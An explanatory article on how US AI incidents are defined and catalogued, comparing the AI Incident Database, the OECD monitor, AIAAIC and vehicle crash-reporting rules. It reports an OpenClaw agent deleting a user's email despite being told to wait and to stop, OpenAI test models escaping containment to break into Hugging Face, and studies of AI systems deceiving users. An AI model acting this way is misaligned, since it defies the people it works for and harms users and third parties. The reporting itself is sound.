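# Reported AI incidents in the United States and how they are catalogued

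## What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system plays a part in harm or in harm that was narrowly avoided. Examples range from a car crash to an invented quotation in a court filing. People who catalogue incidents agree on the clear cases but disagree on borderline ones, mostly over near misses and what it means for a system to go wrong.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while waiting for a ride after football practice. Omnilert software, which scans the school's security camera footage for objects that look like guns, raised an alert. Police pointed a gun at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found a chip bag, according to ABC7's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025).

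The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it, according to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. Omnilert expressed regret and told CNN that "the process functioned as intended." Allen and three other students sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026, as Matthews reported in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026).

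### Incidents, near harm and hazards

The AI Incident Database, a public archive built from published sources, lists the Kenwood case as Incident 1250. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, defines an incident in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) as an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of at least one AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.

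Both definitions of harm are broad. The OECD classes psychological injury as a harm to health and damage to a person's reputation as a harm to rights, and the database's editors also count financial loss and interference with civil liberties. Allen would qualify under either definition, even though he was not physically injured.

The database's definition does differ from the OECD's in using the word "alleged". The database's editors record what public sources allege and do not rule on whether it is true. The OECD's definition omits the word, so applying it requires deciding whether harm took place. Software makes that decision in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which held about 17,600 entries in September 2026. It sorts news stories and attaches an AI-written reason to each label.

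A case counts as near harm, and so as an incident, only if the AI system helped start a chain of events that could readily have hurt someone and something outside the system broke the chain. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not count, because a built-in safeguard contained the problem. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses the database's Incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights, to illustrate behaviour that would have caused harm if the surroundings had been different.

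This distinction is less clear when people are part of the safeguard. The database's editors count human operators and workflows as parts of an AI system, so a worker whose job was to watch the robot might be part of the system. At Kenwood, the officials who cancelled the alert were a planned step in the process. If the principal had seen their message, there would probably have been no incident, just one more cancelled alert among the thousands that staff have received since 2023.

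The OECD classes near misses as hazards rather than incidents, along with every other event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident." The database's closest term is "issue", a harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected. Its editors introduced the term because, two years after the public launch, they had a backlog of submissions that described risks but no specific event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of research in which small changes to a street sign fooled image-recognition software. Nobody had yet used the trick on a real road, so it was an issue. In 2024 the editors planned to harmonise their issues with the OECD's hazards, but the October 2026 guide still uses "issue" and still counts near harm as an incident.

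| What happened | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The system contributed to harm | Incident | Incident |
| Something outside the system prevented the harm | Incident (near harm) | Hazard (near miss) |
| The system's own safeguard prevented the harm | Usually not an incident | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| Researchers found a weakness and nobody has exploited it | Issue | Hazard |
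| Someone did harm with a system that worked | Incident | Incident |

So the same near miss can raise the incident count in one collection and the hazard count in the other.

Atherton and McGregor also exclude what they call ordinary friction, such as a chatbot that is down for an afternoon or a wrong answer that nobody relies on. An outage does not count, even if it draws thousands of complaints, unless it had some consequence, such as interrupted emergency care. The harm need not be grave, however. An invented court case in a filed brief is an incident even if the lawyer later corrects it, while one in a lawyer's private draft is a product error. Failures that occur only in testing normally do not count either. The OECD adds higher tiers for more severe harm, using "serious incident" for events such as a death and "disaster" for a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society.

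### The causal test

An event counts only if the AI system mattered to the outcome. The database's editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. Kenwood clearly meets this test, because without the alert the principal would have had nothing to report and the police would almost certainly not have come. But if a company collects employee data to train an AI model and leaks it through badly set access controls, the editors leave the event out because the AI had no part in the leak.

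Calling an AI system that passes this test "implicated" doesn't mean that it was the only or main cause, that anyone has proved a technical defect, or that the developer (who builds or supplies the system) broke the law. The fault may lie with the deployer, who puts the system to use. The Kenwood detector can count as implicated even if school officials were at fault. The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general for education could not verify the district's claim that it had trained administrators in person, and found that a person zooming in on the Kenwood image on a phone could overlook the cancellation text. In their complaint, which Griffith quotes in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (2026), the students blame school officials for using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts".

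The but-for test is much harder to apply when a system fails to act. Omnilert faces another lawsuit, over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. A student injured there alleges that the company's software was running and did not detect the gunman's pistol before the shots. No court has ruled on the allegation. Even if it is true, applying the test requires estimating how long before the first shot an alert would have gone out, who would have read it, and whether anyone could have got there in time. Paeth and colleagues concede that such counterfactual questions sometimes can't be answered. They would still record these cases, as aviation and computer security do despite similar gaps in their knowledge.

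### Malfunction, misuse and whose intention

Harm from AI can come from malfunction, when a system does not behave as intended, or from misuse, when a person uses a working system to do wrong, such as cloning a voice to commit fraud. Both collections include both kinds. The OECD's definition mentions malfunction separately, but the OECD explains that "use" includes intentional and unintentional misuse. A total of "AI incidents" from either source therefore includes voice-cloning scams as well as robotaxi crashes, and is not a count of malfunctions alone.

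AI systems can cause harm without misuse or a technical fault. Paeth and colleagues point to YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly pushed videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the election. Nobody had to misuse the system, and it may have had no technical fault.

The trouble with the definition of malfunction is the word "intended". Intended by whom? Three invented cases give different answers.

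Suppose a furniture shop instructs its website's chatbot to tell customers that sofas are not returnable, although the shop's own contract allows returns within thirty days. A customer believes the chatbot and loses $900. The chatbot did what the shop, its deployer, wanted, but not what the customer, its user, wanted. Whether it malfunctioned depends on what the developer intended. If the developer meant the model to refuse instructions to deceive customers, then obeying was a malfunction. If the developer meant it to follow whatever a business told it, the model worked and the shop misused it.

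Suppose a delivery robot is programmed to stop whenever its path is unclear. It stops on a kerb ramp, and a man in a wheelchair cannot get out of the road. The software ran as written, but no one at the company wanted the robot to block a ramp, so "the developer's intention" could mean either what the developer wrote or what the developer wanted to achieve. The deployer may notice nothing, since the meal arrives only a little late. The man is not a user of the robot, so an account that considers only the developer, deployer and user leaves out the person in danger.

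In the last case, a programmer asks a coding agent to make a slow report run faster and forbids it to touch the live database. A coding agent is an AI system that works through a task in several steps with tools such as a command line. The agent deletes old customer records from the live database, and the report runs faster. The programmer intended both the goal and the limit, and the agent broke the limit. Anyone who checks only whether the report runs faster will miss this. The developer and the employer would presumably call this a malfunction too, once they found out.

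Omnilert's statement that its product "functioned as intended" at Kenwood may well be true of the design, but it has no bearing on whether the event was an incident, because neither definition requires a malfunction. The company says the product is meant to spot a possible threat and pass it to a human, and it did that. The school district, which deployed the product, meant a cancelled alert to end the matter, but it did not. Education Week's commentary *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (2025) objects that a process which ends with guns pointed at a child cannot be called a success. That objection is about the outcome, whereas Omnilert's statement is about the design.

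### Why anyone keeps such records

The idea comes from aviation. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles airport near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and flew into a mountain. All 92 people on board died. United Airlines had had a similar incident two months before, according to a NASA programme briefing. The pilots had told their own company, but there was no way to share the warning with other airlines, according to a later NASA presentation (2021).

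The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting programme in 1975 but received no reports in six months. The pilots' union argued that the regulator could not be the recipient, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. So NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports in April 1976. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and the FAA gives limited immunity to people who report. The system has since collected more than two million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

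The other model for the AI Incident Database was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme in computer security, which Paeth and colleagues name as an inspiration. The programme gives each reported software flaw a single identifier, so that a company and a government agency can be sure they are discussing the same one. The database's numbered entries identify events in a similar way.

The database borrows from aviation incident reporting but gets its information differently. NASA receives reports from pilots about their own mistakes, while the database relies on public sources, mainly news stories, legal allegations and company disclosures. It will therefore rarely include a near miss that only the engineers saw.

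Other records fill some of the gap, and each kind is created under different conditions. News-based databases add an entry when an editor or a program finds a published report of a new event, and later reports of the same event are added to that entry. Companies file with a regulator when a crash or device failure meets a threshold in the rules. California now sets such a threshold, called a "critical safety incident", for the most capable AI models. Court records are created when someone sues or when a judge checks a citation and finds that the source does not exist. Developers and deployers publish their own accounts when they choose to or when the incident is already public. Outside investigators need legal authority or an invitation. Users post transcripts of exchanges they find strange.

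The Kenwood case appears in several of these, and the accounts differ slightly. Allen told reporters that the police said his chip bag had looked like a gun. The inspector general, who opened an investigation after several complaints, concluded that the position and angle of his hand had set off the alert. In their lawsuit, the students allege that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 per cent.

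## Databases built from news reports

Most public catalogues of AI incidents start from news stories. The AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and AIAAIC, an independent repository, all draw on much the same press. But people write the entries in the AI Incident Database, while software writes the OECD's, and entries based on the same coverage can differ greatly. One event from February 2026 appears in both.

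### The agent in the inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running on a Mac mini, to archive old email. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* that she asked the agent to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting mail anyway. She told it to stop twice, in different words, then ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

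The likely cause is a memory limit. An agent like this can work with only so much text at a time (its context window), including the user's instructions and every email it reads. When the window fills, the software compresses older text to make room, a step called compaction that loses detail. Yue's inbox was large enough to fill the window, and compaction dropped her order to wait for approval but kept the task of clearing the inbox.

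Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox and called the move to her real one a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Readers told her that sending "stop", a built-in OpenClaw command, would have halted the agent. Compaction may not be the whole explanation, however. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and had not worked out whether she missed one.

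It is also unclear how much mail Yue lost. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent wiped her inbox. The entry in the OECD's monitor, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), lists the loss as hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. All these accounts seem to be based on what Yue herself posted.

### From article to record

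A record in the AI Incident Database starts when someone submits a source, entering its web address, title, author, dates and full text. The editors keep the text as published, without advertisements and menus. The database calls this source a report, meaning a piece of evidence. Before creating a record, an editor searches existing records for the same companies, products, places and court cases. The record is the editors' own short account of the event, and Atherton and McGregor tell them not to rely on a headline to decide what the event was.

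A new event must then pass five questions. Applied to Yue's inbox, they come out roughly like this:

1. Is there a specific event? Yes, one agent acted on one inbox. A general worry about agents and email would fail here.
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? Yes, OpenClaw. The exact model behind a system may stay unknown.
3. Did the system help to cause the harm? Yes. Without the agent, nothing would have been deleting her mail.
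4. Was there harm or credible near harm? Lost email is harm to property. If Yue got there before anything was lost, it was a close call.
5. Is the evidence good enough? At least one source has to support the essential facts, and the editor must be able to express any doubt without drifting into speculation. Yue described the event publicly and in detail, and her account did her no favours.

Only the fourth answer is debatable. For near harm, the rescue has to come from outside the system, and Yue might count as part of the system because she was its operator. But the planned safeguard, her approval before each deletion, had already failed. Running to the computer was improvised, so it seems fair to treat it as an outside intervention. This question doesn't matter if the agent did delete hundreds of emails.

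Next the editor chooses a baseline report, the source that establishes the record. Atherton and McGregor rank primary public documents first, such as court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures. Clearly sourced independent journalism comes second, and specialised or local coverage with unique facts comes third. First-hand social media posts come last, for cases where they are the only direct evidence. When sources are of similar quality, editors choose the earliest one without a paywall.

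Incident 1542 has only one report, a Business Insider article about Yue's posts. The ranking therefore places a news story above the first-hand account it is based on. This makes sense for an archive, since a publisher's page is more likely to survive than a post on X and is easier for a stranger to follow, but citing the article instead of the posts does not make the evidence any more independent.

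Later sources about the same event go into the same record. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, the regulator's notice becomes another report, or a "response", in the original incident's record. The same goes for lawsuits, recalls and apologies. Editors rewrite the description only if the new source changes the essential facts.

Editors can record a second event as a variant of the first only if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. If another OpenClaw user lost an inbox to compaction, that would probably be a variant. A different agent that deleted a company's files would get its own record, perhaps with a link. Editors may still create a separate record for a repeat event if merging the two would hide a distinct victim, place or official reaction. They can also create one record for a long campaign and another for a single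 attack within it, if each is useful on its own.

### Dates, titles and fields

Editors date an incident by the day of the harmful event if they can establish it. For harm that built up over time, they use the day it first occurred, and for a connected series of events, the earliest identifiable one. If none of these is known, they use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, then the date of the first public report of the harm, and finally the publication date of the baseline report. Incident 1542 is dated 23 February 2026, but its editor's note does not give the basis for that date. The OECD's entry has the same date, so 23 February may be the day the press began covering the story rather than the day the agent ran.

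An incident's title must be clear to someone who has never heard of the case and must not go beyond what the sources support. In the title of Incident 1542, the editors identify Yue by her job and write that the agent "Reportedly Tried to Delete" her emails. They keep words like "reportedly" and "allegedly" until a court or regulator makes a formal finding or the company admits the event. A settlement without an admission is not enough. The editors may have been more cautious than necessary here, since Yue herself wrote of watching the agent "speedrun deleting your inbox".

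Each entry has a title followed by a neutral description (usually one paragraph of about 500 characters) and then four fields. Editors fill the fields with names and reusable classes, so readers can look up one company or every case of a certain type.

| Field | Entries in Incident 1542 |
|---|---|
| Developer | Peter Steinberger; AI agent system developers |
| Deployer | Summer Yue; AI agent system deployers |
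| Harmed or nearly harmed | Summer Yue; OpenClaw users; email account holders; AI agent system users |
| Implicated systems | OpenClaw; AI agent systems |

The fields correctly list Yue as both the deployer and a victim. They don't list Meta, even though its name is in the title, because it neither built nor ran the agent. A search of these fields for Meta's incidents will therefore miss this one. The fields also omit the language model driving the agent. Editors are not allowed to guess at a developer that no source identifies, even when the guess seems obvious.

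The harmed-party field is harder to defend, because it lists all OpenClaw users and all email account holders when only one person reported a loss. Atherton and McGregor want harmed parties recorded as classes so that researchers can compare records, but they also ask for the narrowest class that fits the event. A count of incidents that "harmed email account holders" would include this one, even though it involved a single inbox.

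Version 2 of the editors' guide came out in October 2026, after the editors had created this record, but much of it describes practices they already followed.

### Nearly four months in the queue

The database created Incident 1542 on 18 June 2026, 115 days after the incident date, although the incident was already well known. By then Yue's post had drawn close to 10 million views, and speakers had discussed it on the main stage of Mobile World Congress in Barcelona.

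*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains how such gaps arise. The database added 148 records from May through July. Some covered recent news, while others came from working through older reporting or following up earlier research. Fewer than 60 of the 148 events happened in those three months, according to the dates in Atherton's list. The records on either side of Yue's are robotaxi cases, most of them months old, which suggests that an editor was clearing a backlog.

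Databases can record a big story much faster. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI admitted this on 21 July, and the AI Incident Database added a record the next day, according to *インシデント 1604* (2026), the Japanese version of the entry.

A rise in new records in a given month is therefore weak evidence that more went wrong in that month. Atherton makes the same point about the number of records from a given place. About fifteen of the 148 records, a tenth of the batch, concern Kosovo. He had noticed stories about AI-generated videos around the country's election, so he looked more closely at the local press and then worked backwards in time. This improved the record, but Kosovo's share of the batch doesn't measure its share of the world's AI problems that spring.

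### The OECD's automatic monitor

The OECD's monitor had an entry on Yue's emails dated 23 February, almost four months before the AI Incident Database had one. Software creates the monitor's entries in a daily run, which the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes.

Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those that cover the same event. The OECD takes the clusters tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each one and discards those that look irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

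The software next applies the same test to the text of the individual articles and gives the entry the most common label. If the summary of a story suggests an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, the entry becomes a hazard. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and the people affected. The system gives it three articles from different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country.

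The last step is meant to catch duplicates. The system compares the new summary with those already in the collection and picks out the ten closest. The language model then checks whether any of the ten describes the same event. If none does, the system creates a new entry.

No step in this process requires an editor to read the result. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the articles, and it labels the summaries as AI-generated.

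In return, the monitor has a collection about ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, which had issued 1,618 record numbers by the end of July 2026. The monitor's current rate is unclear because the OECD's methodology page gives both about 10 and about 30 new incidents and hazards a day without reconciling them. Even the lower figure is about six times the database's rate from May to July.

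### One break-in, ten entries

The summer's agent cases were hard to catalogue under either design. The AI Incident Database has a single record for the Hugging Face break-in, *Incident 1604* (2026), with twelve reports attached. Three are statements from the two companies, and another is a Reuters story about a further victim, a customer of the New York firm Modal Labs. The editor's notes list later developments by date, up to a technical reconstruction that outside researchers published in September.

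The OECD's monitor produced at least ten entries from the same run of coverage. The earliest, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July. Others followed as reporters found new angles. When the FBI's involvement was reported, the monitor created *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). The database's editors covered the Modal Labs customer by adding a report, but the monitor created a new entry, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026). News that the agents had been communicating through a message board led to *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026). In late August, an investigation by the state of Alabama led to *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). The database's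 rules treat an investigation as a response to an event, not as a new event.

The OECD's method explains part of this. The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to end up as a separate event. But the four-day limit cannot explain why the Modal Labs entry is separate from *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), since both are dated 28 July and cover the same break-in. The latter mentions four further platforms, and the duplicate check presumably treated the two entries as different events because the details in their summaries differed.

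The monitor also has the opposite problem, combining separate events in one entry. *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) covers the conduct of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot, presumably because a newspaper article had covered them together. Splitting and combining events distort the count in opposite directions, so no simple correction will turn the number of entries into a number of events.

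The monitor's entries give different dates for the attack. The multi-day breach entry gives 11 to 13 July, which fits the database's date of 11 July. *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) gives 22 July, a day after the monitor's first entry about it.

Some labels are also wrong. The summary of *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* reports unauthorised access at Hugging Face and Modal, but the explanation beneath it says there is "no indication of realized harm" and classifies the event as a hazard. *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* has the same contradiction. Its explanation describes an article about the dangers of AI development and the need for regulation. That may well be the text the labelling model was given, in which case the label fits the article but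 not the event. A count of the monitor's entries could include this one break-in as several incidents and two hazards.

The database covers the attack in a single record, whose harmed-party field lists OpenAI and Hugging Face but not the Modal Labs customer, who appears only in the attached reports. A reader who searches by victim will miss that part of the attack. Atherton and McGregor would allow a second, linked record for a victim whose case is independently documented, so the editors could still add one for the customer.

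### When the news is a study

In March 2026, newspapers covered a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that collected nearly 700 cases of AI systems ignoring instructions or deceiving users. The monitor filed the coverage as one incident, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

The software labelled fourteen of the entry's fifteen articles as incidents. It labelled the other, from The Cool Down, as a hazard because the article stressed what such behaviour might lead to. The entry took the majority label. Seven of the articles are in Greek, which shows that the monitor covers a range of languages a small editorial team would struggle to match. The group also includes a post on Democratic Underground, a political discussion forum, and a piece from End Time Headlines, which covers the news in the light of biblical prophecy,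 although the OECD describes its sources as "reputable international news outlets".

Majority voting offers little protection here because write-ups of the same study are not independent. Fifteen of them will mostly repeat whatever the study or its press release emphasised, so the vote measures how the press framed the story.

The Loss of Control Observatory, which the British government's AI Security Institute funds, later counted more than 300 cases for July. The OECD also recorded this monthly tally as a single incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. Its total therefore counts the 700 cases, the 300 cases and the case of Summer Yue's inbox as one incident each.

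The AI Incident Database classifies a study that reports a pattern without identifying the events as an "issue", not an incident. If the study describes individual cases well enough to show what happened and to whom, editors can give those cases their own records. This rule keeps the incident count cleaner, but hundreds of thinly documented cases may not appear among the incidents.

The database is better for counting events because someone has decided where each event begins and ends. The monitor is better for quickly finding out what the press is reporting, including in languages that the database's editors may not read. Treating the monitor's entries as clusters of news coverage, rather than as separate events, would avoid most of the trouble.

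### AIAAIC and the catalogues of weaknesses

Charlie Pownall, a communications adviser, started AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) in 2019 and runs it with volunteers as an independent public-interest project. Paeth and colleagues note that AIAAIC indexes much the same public reports as the AI Incident Database and the OECD but uses different methods.

AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", and its scope is roughly as broad as its name suggests. It includes software that few people would call AI, such as a fixed formula for allocating benefits, and disputes over systems that may not have hurt anyone yet. A public dispute over a city's plan to buy facial recognition cameras could qualify, whereas the AI Incident Database's editors would classify it as an issue at most. A larger total in AIAAIC would therefore not show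 that its editors had found more harm.

Other catalogues list weaknesses instead of events. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) records ways AI models and systems can fail, and like the AI Incident Database it took inspiration from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that runs that programme, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, illustrated with case studies. In a catalogue of weaknesses, "the agent forgets a safety instruction during compaction" would be one entry, whether one person or ten thousand had lost their inboxes to it. That entry would be useful to an engineer deciding what to fix, but it would not show how often the failure happens or whom it harms.

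### Who does the work

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small American non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Of the five people who wrote the editors' 2024 paper, three worked at UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, and two were affiliated with the Collaborative. They thanked by name four engineers and 96 people who had submitted reports. The database then held more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 web domains.

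The editing team seems small for a collection with worldwide scope. Daniel Atherton is the only editor named on both the OpenClaw and the Hugging Face records. He also co-wrote the guide and wrote the summer roundup, which ends by asking readers for donations. A small team would help explain the Kosovo cluster and the 115-day wait. The OECD's monitor has the backing of an intergovernmental organisation, guidance from an expert group and support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and its software keeps up when the volume of news rises.

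Paeth and colleagues drew lessons from seven years of this work, and several concern events without clear boundaries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the flawed software entered the process. The harm has no clear end either, because some of the families' children went into foster care. The editors made one record of the scandal, though they could have made thousands.

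Repetition is a different problem, because a chatbot with millions of users can make the same mistake thousands of times and no editor will write thousands of records. The editors introduced variants to deal with this, but variants help only if the sources describe each case separately, and often they don't. For example, the federal road safety regulator opened a new investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. The editors put those deaths in one record, Incident 711, because the report they had grouped the crashes together and gave no way to tell them apart.

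The editors also began tagging official responses, a practice borrowed from computer security, in the hope that developers and deployers would add details journalists could not know. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which analysed all 962 incidents then in the database, found very few official responses. The Hugging Face record, with its three company statements, is unusual. OpenAI and Hugging Face were under public pressure to explain an extraordinary event, which most companies with an incident in the database are not.

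### What the press leaves out

Yue's story was newsworthy because she was in charge of keeping AI under control at one of the world's largest technology companies and could not control her own. She also described it vividly ("like I was defusing a bomb"). The underlying weakness is common. Tom's Hardware notes that anyone who has had a long chat with a bot has noticed its memory of earlier instructions fading. This case reached both databases because of whose inbox it was, and the same failure in a dentist's inbox would probably have led to nothing more than a complaint on a forum.

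The people who run these databases know that they miss many incidents. The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that many incidents never become public and that those reported in the media are likely to be a small subset of the total. Atherton and McGregor expect rich countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. They also expect to miss harm inside private organisations and harm that looks like routine administration. For example, if a benefits office's software wrongly delays a few hundred payments, some recipients will write to complain, but no database will include the incident unless a reporter or lawyer connects their letters.

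The topics that news outlets cover also change over time. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of the coverage while others shrink. A shrinking share may mean less harm, or it may mean that outlets have stopped reporting incidents that have become familiar, such as voice-cloning scams.

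Databases built from news reports are weakest on technical failures. A reporter can establish that a car braked on an empty road without learning which sensor, software version or setting was responsible, and the database entry will then lack that information too. Paeth and colleagues point out that even a developer may not know the cause if its logs are incomplete or gone. The OpenClaw case is much better documented than average because Yue understood the technology and described her setup in public, but even she could not fully explain what had happened.

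The AI Incident Database requires a published report for an ordinary incident but not for a variant, which is another case of the same system failing in the same way. Anyone who has seen such a failure can add it to the existing record. The page for Incident 1542 includes the prompt "Seen something similar?" for these submissions, but it lists no variants.

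## Reports that federal and state regulators require on vehicles and medical devices

On 23 January 2026 a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, the same day. Five days later, according to NHTSA, it filed the crash report that federal rules require. Makers of vehicles and medical devices must report certain kinds of harm to the government whether or not journalists hear about the incident, a duty that few other AI companies have.

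### The federal crash order

NHTSA began requiring reports on vehicles in 2021, under a Standing General Order that it has since amended three times. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the companies on an attached list, which includes carmakers, suppliers of driving software and operators of robotaxis and shuttles. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to file reports.

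The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but the human driver has to pay attention the whole time. Waymo's cars have the first kind. Tesla's Autopilot is an example of the second, and so is the product Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving. The rules are stricter for automated driving systems:

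| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, a struck pedestrian or cyclist, or an opened air bag | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, where the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Monthly report | No report |
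| Other property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | No report |

The five-day period starts when the company learns of the crash, which may be long after it happened. The system must have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, and even a failed attempt to switch it on counts. Under this rule, a company cannot leave out a crash because its software handed back control a second before impact. Software recorded as "engaged" may therefore not have been steering when the car hit something.

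Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the worst crashes and had to report any property damage involving an automated car. They also had to report Level 2 crashes that ended with a tow truck. The law firm Sidley judged in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the amendment "significantly eases" some of the obligations. The $1,000 threshold mostly excludes small bumps in which somebody else hits the robotaxi. Companies must still report a robotaxi that scrapes a parked car. A fall in the number of reports after June 2025 could be due to the new rules alone, so the old and new counts should not go on one chart without a warning.

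The current order runs for three years from 24 April 2025, so it expires in April 2028. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* gives April 2026, which fits the previous version, issued in April 2023. NHTSA has announced plans to turn the order into a permanent rule. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports keeping the reports mandatory.

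### What NHTSA publishes

NHTSA posts the reports as spreadsheets. The files described in NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cover 16 June 2025 to 15 May 2026. They give the company, the vehicle, the type of road, what the car hit and a short narrative. The agency removes the exact day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number.

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three more items as business secrets: the version of the driving software, whether the car was in conditions the software was designed for, and the narrative. These are the items an outsider would most want when judging whether the software was at fault. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal American crashes in which Tesla had reported one of its systems as engaged, but redactions limited what they could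 learn.

The spreadsheet can also contain several rows for one crash, because a company may file several versions of a report, and two companies may file on the same crash if they have different information. NHTSA assigns a common identifier to help users match these reports, but matching can fail when a vehicle number is missing or wrong. The agency warns that the totals in its charts may also exceed the number of crashes.

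Comparing companies is even harder because they don't all learn about crashes in the same way. A carmaker whose vehicles send back data after a crash may know within minutes that an air bag opened, while a competitor without that technology may find out weeks later from a customer complaint, or never. The first company will then have more crashes on file simply because it knows about more of them. Companies must also report unverified allegations, and they have no duty to seek further details.

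### California's reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for self-driving cars, collects its own collision reports. Permit holders have ten days to report any collision that causes injury, death or property damage. California does not apply the federal $1,000 threshold, so its files can include a dented bumper that the federal files omit. They do not include collisions of Teslas running driver assistance, because a Level 2 system does not need a permit.

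The state's other well-known record is the disengagement report. Companies that test self-driving cars file one every year, listing each time the system gave up control or the safety driver took over for safety reasons. Miles per disengagement, which newspapers used to rank companies, is a poor basis for comparison because companies have some discretion over which takeovers count, and one that tests on quiet suburban roads will look better than one that tests in central San Francisco. The reports also leave out commercial driverless service, which now matters most to the public.

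In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of system failures, and adding data on hard braking and on cars that stop and block the road. Starting in July 2026, a separate state law, AB 1777, allows police to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The manufacturer must then send the notice to the DMV. These notices should document some traffic violations that don't result in a collision.

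### What Cruise left out

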